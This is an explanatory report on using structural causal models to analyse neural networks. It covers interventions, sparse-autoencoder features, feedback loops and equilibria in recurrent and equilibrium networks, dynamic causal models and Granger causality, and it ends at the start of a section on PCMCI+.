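# Structural causal models of recurrent and cyclic dynamics inside neural networks

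## What is a structural causal model, and in what sense is a neural network one?

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables with one equation for each. Each equation gives a variable's value from its direct causes, and together the equations determine what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. Economists and epidemiologists use such models to work out the effects of policies and treatments. Researchers who study artificial neural networks use them to study which of the quantities a network computes between its input and output influence which others.

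*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers were doing such work before it had that name. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman followed the internal states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word, and later that decade other researchers rewrote recurrent networks as finite-state automata (machines with a short list of states and rules for moving between them). A recurrent network feeds its state back into itself, so a causal graph of it can contain loops.

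### Activations, the residual stream and features

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds constants and puts each result through a simple nonlinear function σ:

new activations = σ(W × old activations + b)

Training sets the weights W and the constants b, which then stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, and a neuron is a unit that holds one of them.

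Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have a running total. The text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token gets a vector. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write a token's new vector after one layer as the sum of its old vector, the output of an attention layer (which also draws on earlier tokens) and the output of a small feedforward network (which works on this token alone). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. It does no processing itself, but it carries information between all the layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

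Single neurons are poor variables for a causal graph, even though they are the obvious choice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and that attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) have the same problem. The coordinates of the residual stream are even worse candidates because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior.

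So researchers look for directions in activation space instead. A feature is a quantity that they read from the activations and take to represent a concept. It is usually the strength of the activations along one of these directions. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features have to share neurons.

The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is an early application to language models. The SAE computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary, sets negative strengths to zero, and rebuilds the activation vector as

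activation ≈ constant + strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the strength measures how much of a unit an input uses, and the direction specifies what the unit represents. The dictionaries are large. For example, one SAE for the language model Llama 3.1 8B in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) has 65,536 features for input vectors of 4,096 numbers, and only a small number of those features should be active at once.

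An SAE learns its features without labels. A person or another model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) stresses that one cannot tell from such a label what changes in the computation when someone suppresses the feature. It is also unclear how much of the odd behaviour of SAE features comes from the network and how much from the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic data built from known features. Three of them accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of those features. The known features were independent of each other, unlike real ones, and the paper presents the result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs. Still, a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the nodes of a feature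 graph are units the network uses.

### Variables, equations and interventions

McGrath and colleagues give the standard definition of an SCM. It has four parts:

- exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- endogenous variables, whose values the model determines;
- one function for each endogenous variable, which computes its value from its direct causes (its parents);
- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

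The equations determine the graph, which has an arrow from A to B whenever A appears in the equation for B. They contain more information than the graph, because an arrow doesn't specify how B depends on A.

The model is causal because it has a rule for interventions. The intervention do(x = v) replaces the equation for x with the constant v and leaves every other equation unchanged. *Causal Models* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the knob on high, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If an intervention then sets the flame to low, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays high, because the intervention can change only the flame and what depends on it.

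Seeing that a variable has some value and giving it that value can therefore lead to different predictions. Take three variables. The exogenous variable z is 1 on half of all occasions and 0 on the other half, and the other two follow from it:

x = z

y = x + 2z

For example, z could be something in the input, x an internal feature that copies it, and y an output that depends on both. If an observer sees x = 1, then z must also be 1, and y = 1 + 2 = 3. If an experimenter instead sets x to 1, the equation x = z no longer applies. In that case z is still 1 only half of the time, so y is 3 half of the time and 1 otherwise, with an average of 2.

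| | Average y at x = 0 | Average y at x = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x observed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| x set from outside | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Because z is a common cause of x and y, somebody who had only recordings of x and y would find that y = 3x always holds, and would overestimate x's influence on y by a factor of three. Neither more recordings nor a recording of z would correct the error, since x and z never differ unless an experimenter intervenes to make them differ. Features inside a language model are in a similar position, because they all depend on the same text.

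### A network is already a causal model

A feedforward network, one whose connections run only from earlier layers to later ones, is easy to translate into an SCM. The input is the exogenous variable, the activations and outputs are the endogenous variables, the weights supply the equations, and the wiring is the graph. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, remark that networks "can be trivially interpreted as SCMs", and that a recurrent network fits the same scheme once one draws a separate copy of it for each time step. Interpreting a network as an SCM does not imply that it has learned a causal model of the world its training data describe, and McGrath and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it has.

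A neural network is also unusually easy to study as a causal system. In the running example of *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), the network has no internal randomness, so the input and the intervention together determine every activation. An experimenter can also easily set a neuron to zero, replace the computation of a group of neurons with a simpler formula, or paste in an activation from a run on a different input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with the weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure or manipulate the small parts so precisely.

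At this level, the causal graph is already known, because anyone with the weights can look it up. An epidemiologist, by contrast, has to find out whether A causes B or B causes A. Experiments on the network do not add to the graph either. Bleher (2026) observes in *The Tangled Web They Weave* that interventions on individual neurons reveal a causal link to all neurons downstream and so reproduce the network's architecture. This happens because each neuron in a fully connected network has a weight to every neuron in the next layer, so changing one will in general change everything after it, if only slightly. The resulting graph has nearly every arrow it could have, and it would look the same for two networks of the same shape that do quite different things.

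### The readable graph has to be fitted

Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers already have every low-level causal fact about a neural network, including every weight, but that these facts do not help people understand it. For example, the exact causal graph of the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied is available, but no one can make sense of it.

At the other extreme, one can write any network as a causal model with a single variable whose equation is the entire network, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes. This model is also correct but useless as an explanation. The interesting models lie between these extremes, with perhaps a dozen features as nodes and a few arrows among them, and the researcher chooses the nodes.

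That choice affects what the arrows mean because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, whether one variable is a direct cause of another depends on which other variables the model includes. In the three-variable example, omitting x is harmless, since the equation y = 3z remains and is right for every intervention on z. Omitting z is harmful because no equation for y in terms of x alone is right for both recordings and interventions. A graph over a few features of a language model omits almost all of the model's variables, and its author usually cannot tell whether the omissions are harmless.

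So the coarse graph, unlike the exact one, is an estimate, and it can be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this its central argument. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" responses because their analysis had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights. On 300 film reviews, an uncorrected analysis found internal quantities that correlated with whether the review was positive, although the network had learned nothing. An explanation of a network, on this view, is a surrogate model, a simpler model that someone fits in order to answer chosen causal questions about the network. It can fail in four ways:

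- the estimate varies with the data sample or the random seed;
- even the best model of the chosen type fits badly;
- several incompatible models fit equally well;
- the quantity that the researcher measured is not the one that the claim is about.

The paper considers the third the deepest, and this seems right, because better statistics can reduce the first but will not distinguish between models that fit equally well.

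Bleher's own method had a similar problem. It searches for links from whole groups of neurons to other neurons, which a plain wiring graph cannot show. In tiny hand-built networks it recovered the pathways he had designed, and in trained networks it found much larger structures, with up to 365 elements compared with at most 23 in the hand-built ones. But networks with random weights gave structures of comparable size. For one of the two architectures, five of the twelve structures from untrained networks were larger than the trained network's structure for the same class of input. Bleher concludes that a structure's size and dimension do not show that training produced it.

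### What "mechanism" means

The word "mechanism" has several uses in this literature. Geiger and colleagues use it for the equation of a single variable. Philosophers sometimes mean more by it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal models rest on a difference-making notion of causation (roughly, that changing the cause would change the effect) and not on a mechanistic one. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve other practical goals with it. In this report, a mechanism is a description that predicts what the network does under interventions and identifies the parts and paths that produce that behaviour.

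The three-variable example shows why both halves of this definition matter. The statement "y rises by 3 when z goes from 0 to 1" correctly predicts the effect of an intervention, but it doesn't identify the paths that produce that effect. If x is held fixed during the same intervention, y rises by only 2. A description that separates the direct path from z to y, which contributes 2, from the path through x, which contributes 1, correctly predicts both results.

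A description can also name a network's parts and still predict badly. McGrath and colleagues measured how much each layer of their model contributes directly to the output on prompts that call for factual recall. They then replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the resulting loss was smaller than the layer's direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers also lose an input they rely on. In one example, they disabled attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 increased its own contribution and made up for part of the loss. The list of direct contributions was accurate for the intact network, but it led to the wrong prediction for the damaged one because it left out how one layer's output changes what a later layer does.

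## What does a loop in a causal graph mean for a network that computes in steps?

A computer that runs a neural network normally works out each number from numbers it already has. No number depends on itself, so a causal graph with a separate node for every number has no loops. Loops appear when researchers draw a simpler graph, or when they describe the state in which a network comes to rest instead of the steps that lead there. People use the word "cyclic" for three different things:

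- a graph that shows each feature once although the network computes it repeatedly, so that arrows from different steps join into a loop;
- a set of equations that must all hold at the same time, with y in the equation for x and x in the equation for y;
- a state that keeps returning to the same values after a fixed number of steps, which mathematicians call a periodic orbit.

### Loops that come from merging time steps

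Suppose that a recurrent network has two features, x and y, and that each influences the other's next value:

x(t+1) = a·y(t) + e1

y(t+1) = b·x(t) + e2

Here t counts the steps, a and b are fixed strengths, and e1 and e2 are exogenous variables, such as a constant input or a push from an experimenter. The unrolled graph has a separate copy of x and y for every step. It has no loops because its arrows always run forward in time, such as from x(1) to y(2) and from y(2) to x(3). The summary graph merges all copies of x into one node and all copies of y into another. Its arrows from x to y and from y to x form a loop.

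Even this loop doesn't prove that a feature influences itself. If the network stops after one update, x(1) has influenced y(2) and y(1) has influenced x(2), but neither feature has had time to affect its own later value. The summary graph would be the same if the network ran for a thousand steps.

Graphs without loops can also be ambiguous about time. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (2025) uses the example of a graph with an arrow from aspirin to headache and no arrow back. The missing arrow could mean that headaches do not lead people to take aspirin. Or the graph could describe only headaches that come after the aspirin, and so not show whether a headache affects later aspirin use.

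A periodic orbit is a repeating sequence of values, and seeing one in a network's activations is not evidence of a loop between distinct features. For example, a single feature with the equation x(t+1) = −x(t) alternates between 1 and −1 forever if it starts at 1, and the only arrow in its summary graph runs from x to itself. A loop between distinct features also does not have to produce an oscillation. With small enough values of a and b, the two features above settle to constant values.

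### Where neural networks have feedback

A recurrent network applies the same equations at every step, and each new state depends on the previous one. Some transformers similarly run the same block of layers several times, feeding the block's output back in as its input. In both cases the feedback takes time, and one can unroll it by drawing a copy of the network or block for each repetition.

Deep equilibrium models work differently. Their designer chooses a function f and defines the network's internal state as a vector z that satisfies

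z = f(z, input)

A numerical solver searches for such a z, and the network computes its output from that z. Here the simultaneous equations are part of the network's definition, not an approximation a researcher made afterwards. The solver also works in steps, but two solvers can take different steps and arrive at the same z.

Language models also get feedback through the text they write. Each token the model produces becomes part of the input it uses to compute the next one. In an ordinary transformer, this is the only way a feature in a late layer can influence a feature in an early layer. Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, but the new token enters at the bottom of the network. An experimenter can cut this feedback by supplying the text in advance, so that the model's outputs no longer affect its input.

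A single pass through a transformer has no feedback. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting and modifying language models, explains that attention first adds its output to the residual stream, and the feedforward network then works on the sum. Each step uses only values that already exist. A graph of the pass can still contain a loop if it uses a single node for each concept across all layers. For example, feature A in layer 5 might influence feature B in layer 10, while B in layer 5 influences A in layer 10. With one node per feature and layer, these are two separate arrows, but merging the layers turns them into a loop. If the graph also counts time in tokens, both arrows have a lag of 0, because each cause and its effect fall on the same token. The graph then seems to show two features determining each other instantaneously, although no part of the network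 computes them that way.

### Unrolling a recurrent network

Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured how much each input of a recurrent network affects each output by working with the unrolled network. They unrolled it to avoid loops, because a causal model with feedback loops may not determine a unique probability distribution over its variables.

Next they removed the hidden states by substituting each hidden state's equation into the equations that use it. This leaves a smaller model with only inputs and outputs, in which an input can have arrows to the outputs at its own step and at later steps. The substitution always works in an unrolled network because one can start at the first step and move forward, but it can fail in a model with loops.

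Unrolling still leaves a problem when a network's output at one step becomes its input at the next. To find the effect of an input, the basic method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues sets that input to a chosen value and averages over the other inputs, assuming that inputs do not cause one another. This assumption is reasonable for a network that reads a fixed sequence, but they note that it fails when outputs are fed back, because changing an early input then changes the later ones. The researcher then has to choose which effect to measure. Holding the later inputs fixed isolates the influence that travels through the hidden states. Letting them change also includes the influence that travels through the network's output, and this total effect is the relevant one for a model that is writing text.

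### Equations for a state at rest

If the two features from the beginning of this section stop changing, x(t+1) equals x(t) and y(t+1) equals y(t), so one can drop the time index:

x = a·y + e1

y = b·x + e2

A pair of values that satisfies both equations is an equilibrium. Substituting one equation into the other gives

x = (e1 + a·e2) / (1 − ab)

y = (e2 + b·e1) / (1 − ab)

If a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, and an experimenter adds a constant push of e1 = 1 while e2 stays at 0, then x = 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 and y ≈ 1.33. The push raises x by more than 1 because x raises y, which raises x again.

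The step-by-step process converges to the same equilibrium. Starting from zero, x takes the values 1, 1, 1.4, 1.4, 1.56, 1.56 and so on. Each trip round the loop takes two steps and adds 0.4 times as much as the trip before, and the sum 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … approaches 1.67. The equilibrium equations therefore describe a network well if it runs for long enough, but less well if it stops after four steps, when x has reached only 1.4. Similarly, Weinberger (2019) interprets causal models in general as applying to systems that the modeller treats as static, which involves assumptions about the timescale.

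If a rises to 1.5 and b stays at 0.8, the formula gives x = 1/(1 − 1.2) = −5 and y = −4. These values satisfy both equations, but they are negative even though the push on x is positive and each feature raises the other. The network never reaches them, because each trip round the loop adds 1.2 times as much as the one before, and x grows without limit.

With a = 1.5 and b = −0.8, a higher x lowers y, and a lower y lowers x. The equilibrium is x = 0.45 and y = −0.36, but full updates overshoot it by more and more, on alternating sides. If each feature instead moves only halfway from its old value to the value given by its equation, the equilibrium stays the same and the network reaches it.

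| a | b | Update | x at equilibrium | x after 10 steps | x after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | full | 1.67 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | full | −5 | 7.44 | 25.96 |
| 1.5 | −0.8 | full | 0.45 | 1.59 | −2.36 |
| 1.5 | −0.8 | half | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

Under full updates, the distance from the equilibrium changes by a factor of ab every two steps, so the network settles only if ab lies between −1 and 1. With half-size updates, the network also settles when ab = −1.2, because smaller updates reduce the overshoot. It still fails to settle when ab = 1.2, because the features push each other further in the same direction however small the updates are.

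The last two rows of the table have identical equilibrium equations, so they can't be told apart from those equations alone. Whether the equilibrium matters depends on the kind of network. In a recurrent network with a = 1.5 and b = 0.8, the equilibrium value of −5 doesn't describe anything the network does. In a deep equilibrium model with the same equations, a solver based on Newton's method would return exactly −5, and the network would use that value.

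### When the equations have no solution, or several

Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, worked out which parts of the usual theory still hold when a causal model can contain loops. In one of their motivating examples, the price of a product depends on supply and demand, which in turn depend on the price. They observe that the process behind such a system has no loops over time, and that the loops arise when a modeller approximates the process over time or describes its equilibrium.

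A model without loops always has exactly one solution for each setting of the exogenous variables, because one can compute the variables in order. A model with loops can have many solutions or none. For example, any pair of equal numbers solves the equations x = y and y = x, but no pair solves x = y + 1 and y = x. In the notation of the linear example, both cases have ab = 1, so the denominator 1 − ab is zero.

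Non-linear equations can fail in more varied ways. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, give the example

x = y − y² + e²

y = x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives y² = e², so the solutions are x = y = |e| and x = y = −|e|. Without the term −y², there is no solution unless e is 0. Both models have the same loop between x and y, so the graph alone does not determine how many solutions there are.

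#### How an intervention can remove the solution

A model can also start out with exactly one solution and lose it when someone intervenes. The 2016 paper demonstrates this with three variables:

x1 = x2 + e1

x2 = x1 + x3 + e2

x3 = −x1 + e3

These equations have a single solution, in which x1 = e1 + e2 + e3, x2 = e2 + e3 and x3 = −e1 − e2. The intervention do(x3 = 1) replaces the last equation with x3 = 1. The first two then become x1 = x2 + e1 and x2 = x1 + 1 + e2, which can both hold only if e1 + e2 = −1. This has probability zero because the exogenous variables in the example are continuous random numbers. Adding a second intervention, do(x2 = 1), restores a solution, because x1 is then 1 + e1.

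Running the equations in steps helps explain why there is no solution when x3 is set to a constant. With half-size updates, the original system settles at its equilibrium because x3 limits growth: a rise in x1 lowers x3, which lowers x2 and then x1. Setting x3 to a constant removes this feedback, leaving a loop in which x1 and x2 each take on the other's full value, with an extra 1 added every round. If the exogenous variables are all 0, both keep growing for as long as the process runs. Freezing one feature of a recurrent network could cause the same problem, because that feature might be keeping the others within bounds.

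This cannot happen in the two-variable linear example, because setting either x or y from outside removes one of the two arrows and breaks the loop. An intervention can cause this problem only if it leaves another loop intact.

Because of such cases, Bongers and his co-authors define a causal model by its equations alone and treat the solutions separately. An intervention is then always a well-defined change to the equations, even if the new equations have no solution.

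#### Simple models

Bongers and colleagues use the term simple SCM for models that avoid these problems. In a simple SCM, the equations for any subset of the variables have exactly one solution when all the other variables are fixed, whatever their values. Every model without loops meets this condition, and so do some models with loops. Every intervention on a simple SCM therefore has a well-defined outcome, and the arrows keep their ordinary causal interpretation.

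One can also remove variables from a simple SCM by substitution and still correctly predict the effects of interventions on the rest. This is not always possible when an SCM has loops. In the three-variable example, a model of x3 alone would require solving the equations for x1 and x2 at each value of x3, but they have no solution for almost all values of x3. This is a serious restriction for graphs of neural network features, which always leave out most of the network.

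The linear example with two features is simple whenever ab is not 1. That includes a = 1.5 and b = 0.8, where the recurrent network diverges. The theory establishes whether the equations determine an equilibrium, but whether a network reaches that equilibrium depends on how it updates its state, which the equations don't specify. Someone who fits a simple SCM to a recurrent network therefore still has to check that the network converges.

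### Three equilibria and an oscillation

The linear examples grow without limit because nothing restrains them. Real networks usually contain functions that flatten out, such as tanh, which is close to its input for small values and never leaves the range from −1 to 1. Take two features with

x = tanh(2y)

y = tanh(2x)

These equations have three solutions: both features are 0, both are about 0.96, or both are about −0.96. The model is therefore not simple. The equilibrium at 0 is unstable. If both features start slightly above 0, they climb to 0.96, and if both start slightly below it, they fall to −0.96. A network like this can store one bit, since it stays in whichever outer state it reaches. The equations alone do not determine which state it reaches, because that depends on where the network started.

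If the network updates both features simultaneously, it can also oscillate, which the list of equilibria doesn't show. If it starts at x = 0.96 and y = −0.96, the new x is tanh(2 × −0.96) = −0.96 and the new y is tanh(2 × 0.96) = 0.96, so the two values swap. They swap back at the next step and continue like this forever. The oscillation is also stable. From x = 0.5 and y = −0.5, the size of both features grows to 0.76, 0.91 and 0.95 over three steps while their signs keep alternating.

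A single intervention can start the oscillation. If the network is at rest with both features at 0.96 and an experimenter sets x to −0.96 for one step, the features alternate from then on. A model with only the equilibrium equations cannot predict this, because the oscillating state never satisfies them.

The order of the updates matters too. If the network first computes the new x and then uses it to compute the new y, it reaches an equilibrium within one round from the same starting point. Half-size updates also remove the oscillation. All three networks have the same equilibrium equations and the same loop in the summary graph.

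Recordings of the oscillating network would also be misleading. Whenever x is high, y is low, so their values at the same moment are perfectly negatively correlated, although each feature raises the other. The average of x over time is 0, which is its value at the equilibrium where the network does not settle.

### Layers treated as time

Researchers sometimes treat the layers of an ordinary transformer as moments in time, even though the transformer does not repeat its layers. The successive states of the residual stream then form a path through activation space. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, followed this path in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the residual stream at two points in each of the 32 layers, always at the last token, for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. This gives a series of 64 values for each of the 4,096 coordinates.

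They plotted each coordinate's value against its slope, or how fast the value changes from layer to layer, and counted the resulting curve's rotations. The average was 10.74 rotations, but about 0 when they shuffled the order of the layers. They describe the curves as resembling unstable periodic orbits, which a system would follow forever if it were exactly on them but leaves after the slightest disturbance.

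The rotations are much weaker evidence than this comparison suggests. In a plot of a value against its slope, any value that goes up and down will keep circling in the same direction, because the point moves right while the slope is positive and left while it is negative.

Suppose that the 64 values form a random walk, in which each value differs from the one before by an independent, normally distributed amount, and that the slope at each point is the average of the changes just before and after it. The curve's direction then turns by π/(2√2), or about 1.11 radians, per step on average. This gives about 11 rotations over the whole series, close to the 10.74 in Llama. The near-zero count for shuffled layers suggests that shuffling broke the link between each value and its slope, so the comparison does not rule out a random walk. Any network whose layers add loosely related amounts to a running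 total would probably produce something like a random walk.

The concept of a periodic orbit also fits Llama poorly, because it belongs to a system that applies the same rule repeatedly, whereas each layer of Llama has its own weights and the pass ends after the last one. Fernando and Guitchounts say that transformers lack the inherent dynamics over time that recurrent networks have. Many of their curves spiral outwards and circle several different centres, so they do not return to where they began. The analogy would hold much better in a transformer that reuses a single block, because the rule would be the same at each repetition. In recurrent networks, periodic orbits are well defined, and researchers have found them in trained ones.

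In a more informative experiment from the same paper, Fernando and Guitchounts moved the residual stream to points on a grid in a two-dimensional plane and tracked where the later layers took it. After a move at layer 7, 15 or 23, the state tended to return towards its usual path. After a move at layer 0 or 31, it often ended up far away. They caution that such large jumps may not show how a model responds to subtler changes. Even at face value, the result does not require feedback, because later layers can compensate for a disturbance in earlier ones even when information only moves forward. In the work of McGrath and colleagues, for example, attention layer 20 compensated for a disturbance in layer 18.

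A later paper, *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), also uses the movement from layer to layer, this time to study errors in reasoning. It reports that knowing this movement is not enough to determine what the network computed.

### Keeping time in the model

Most of the difficulties with loops come from leaving out time, so an obvious remedy is to include it. *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* treats the equations of a causal model as mechanisms that take the values of the exogenous variables over time and produce the values of the other variables over time. This interpretation removes the need to forbid loops.

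*Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Boeken and Mooij, 2024) develops the idea further. In a dynamic SCM, a variable is a function of time rather than a single number, so x stands for its whole course over time. The equation for x at time t may use only the values of the other variables up to and including t. *Dynamic Structural Causal Modeling for Sleep* (2026), which applies such models, states the same condition.

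The words "and including" permit links with a lag of 0, which could in principle form loops of their own. A network that computes in steps has no such loops if its model has a time index for each step. We can then calculate every value in order, and each input and each intervention leads to exactly one result.

The collapsed graph of a dynamic SCM has one node for each variable's entire trajectory over time and can contain loops, like a summary graph. The time-split graph divides each trajectory at chosen moments and has a separate node for each piece, like an unrolled graph. Boeken and Mooij show that splitting loses no information, since rejoining the pieces restores the original model. A researcher can therefore draw the compact graph with loops and still find the timing in the model's equations.

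#### Interventions with a time attached

Keeping time in the model also makes clear which intervention someone means. In a dynamic SCM, one can set a variable for its entire course, for an interval or at a single moment. The linear example shows the difference. With a = 0.5, b = 0.8 and e1 = 1, the network is at rest at x = 1.67 and y = 1.33.

If an experimenter holds x at 0 permanently, y falls to 0 and stays there. The equilibrium equations give the same answer for do(x = 0). If the experimenter sets x to 0 for only one step, y falls to 0 at the next step, returns to 1.33, dips to 0.8 and gradually settles back at 1.33. The equilibrium equations cannot represent this second experiment. In a language model, the corresponding choice is between changing a feature at one token and changing it at every token from then on.

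Adding a constant to a feature is a third kind of experiment. It changes e1 but keeps the equation for x, so the loop still operates and can amplify the change, as it did when adding 1 raised x by 1.67. Setting x with do(x = v) stops x from depending on y, so x stays at v. Activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen vector to a network's activations while it runs, usually works like adding a constant, so a feature with feedback can change by more than the amount added.

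Boeken and Mooij (2026), in *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations*, model the repressilator, a set of genes in the bacterium *E. coli*. Three of the genes form a loop in which lacI suppresses tetR, tetR suppresses cI, and cI suppresses lacI. The protein levels oscillate, rising and falling in turn. To model switching lacI off, Boeken and Mooij replace the equation for its messenger RNA, the molecule from which the cell makes the protein, with the value 0 at all times. Nothing then suppresses tetR, so it rises to a high level and keeps cI low. The model predicts each protein's level over time, both before and after the change, whereas a list of equilibria would omit the oscillation.

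They also stress that each equation represents a mechanism, not only a numerical relationship. One could rewrite x = a·y + e1 as y = (x − e1)/a without changing which values satisfy it. But then y would have a different equation, the arrow would point the other way, and interventions on x and y would have different effects. We cannot tell which version is right by fitting the values alone.

The 2026 paper corrects several results of the 2024 paper, which claimed that a broad class of continuous-time models with random disturbances was simple in the sense of Bongers and colleagues. The argument for that claim had a gap. The new paper proves the main conclusions in another way, under a weaker condition. The problem does not arise for a network whose every step depends only on earlier steps, because one can compute the solution directly.

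#### Recording too rarely

Dynamic SCMs do not help with information that a researcher never recorded. Boeken and Mooij show that sampling a process at only some moments, unlike splitting, loses information, and that one cannot in general recover the original model from the sampled one. The 2026 paper adds that the sampled model can suggest a causal structure that differs from the real one.

In the linear example, recording every second step is enough to hide the loop. Putting the equations for one step into those for the next gives

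x(t+2) = ab·x(t) + e1 + a·e2

y(t+2) = ab·y(t) + e2 + b·e1

In these equations, x and y each depend on their own earlier value and on the exogenous variables. There is no arrow between them, although in the network they influence each other at every step. Interventions would not reveal the mistake, because if an experimenter changes x at one recorded step, y changes at the unrecorded step that follows and no longer shows the effect at the next recorded step.

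Recording the oscillating network only at every second step hides the oscillation. The recorded values stay at 0.96 for x and −0.96 for y, so the network appears to have settled into a state that satisfies neither of its equations.

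## How is a causal graph estimated from recorded activations?

Causal discovery means estimating a causal graph from data with an algorithm that rests on stated assumptions. Most of the algorithms come from statistics and from fields such as economics and climate science, where researchers can record a system but often can't experiment on it. Applying one to a neural network takes six steps:

1. Choose the variables, such as a dozen SAE features or all the units of a small recurrent network.
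2. Define the time step. It could be one update of a recurrent network, one token of a language model, or one complete run until the network settles. A step that is too long can hide a loop, as when someone records only every second update.
3. Record the variables on many inputs and, if possible, again while setting or pushing some of them.
4. Estimate the graph, that is, which variables have arrows to which others and at what lag.
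5. Fit the equations, for example by regressing each variable on its direct causes.
6. Check the model's predictions, preferably on interventions that played no part in the fitting.

The choice of time step limits which algorithms can estimate the graph. Granger causality and PCMCI+ need a series of values over time, while other methods work with a single settled value of each variable per run.

### Granger causality

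The economist Clive Granger proposed a test in 1969 that asks whether the past of x improves the prediction of y. The researcher fits two equations to the recordings, one without x and one with it:

y(t) = p1·y(t−1) + p2·y(t−2) + … + error

y(t) = q1·y(t−1) + q2·y(t−2) + … + r1·x(t−1) + r2·x(t−2) + … + error

The strength of the link is the logarithm of the ratio of the first equation's error variance to the second's. It is zero if x doesn't improve the prediction. If other features were also recorded, both equations include their past values, so the strength reflects only information from x that the other features don't supply.

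The test finds both arrows of a loop when each acts with a lag. In the two-feature example from the previous section, x(t+1) = 0.5·y(t) + e1 and y(t+1) = 0.8·x(t) + e2, where e1 and e2 are independent random numbers with variance 1, drawn afresh at every step. The best prediction of y from its own past has an error variance of 1.64. Adding the past of x reduces this to 1, so the link from x to y has strength ln(1.64/1) ≈ 0.49. For the link from y to x, the variances are 1.25 and 1, and the strength is about 0.22.

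Granger causality finds neither influence if e1 and e2 are constant. y(t+2) then equals 0.4·y(t) plus a constant, so y's own past predicts y perfectly and adding x cannot improve the prediction, even though x is the only feature that influences y directly. Granger causality therefore requires ongoing randomness, which a neural network may not have.

Asadpour and Wong-Lin (2024) made an early attempt to apply multivariate Granger causality to a network with several stable states, in *Can multivariate Granger causality detect directed connectivity*. Their network simulates how an animal chooses between left and right. It has two competing sensorimotor units, an inhibitory unit, a unit that encodes uncertainty and two motor units. They knew the network's wiring, so they could check the estimated graph against it.

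They simulated 2,000 decisions at each of several difficulty levels and analysed correct and wrong decisions separately. The test assumes that the signals' statistics stay the same over time, which is untrue during a decision, so they applied it within short sliding windows. The links showed up when the two inputs differed by less than 4% and the window lasted 100 milliseconds, but not with easier decisions or longer windows. Correct and wrong decisions gave different graphs, which together contained most of the true connections. Some connections were missing because the units involved were barely active, and some links were false, mostly where one unit influenced another only through a third.

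This result is moderately encouraging for a network whose wiring is known. Without that knowledge, a researcher would have several different graphs and little basis for choosing between them, and merging them would keep every false link from each one. Asadpour and Wong-Lin recommend the method for initial exploration and note that it assumes linear relationships.

### How a hidden feature creates a false link

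A more serious problem is that x can help to predict y without influencing it. Suppose that a hidden feature h takes a new random value at every step, and that it drives x after one step and y after two:

x(t) = h(t−1) + noise

y(t) = h(t−2) + noise

All three sources of randomness have variance 1. In a language model, h could be a feature that responds to certain words, while x and y react to it one and two tokens later. Since x reacts first, it helps predict y.

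| Past values used to predict y | Error variance |
|---|---|
| y | 2 |
| y and x | 1.5 |
| y and h | 1 |
| y, x and h | 1 |

A researcher who recorded only x and y would find that x Granger-causes y with a strength of ln(2/1.5) ≈ 0.29. The fitted equation would be y(t) = 0.5·x(t−1), which predicts that raising x by 2 raises y by 1, but y would not change. The direction of the false arrow would seem plausible because y's past does not help predict x. More recordings would only make the researcher more confident in this false arrow.

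Recording h solves the problem because x then adds nothing, as the last two rows show. Changing x at random and measuring whether y responds also solves it.

### PCMCI+

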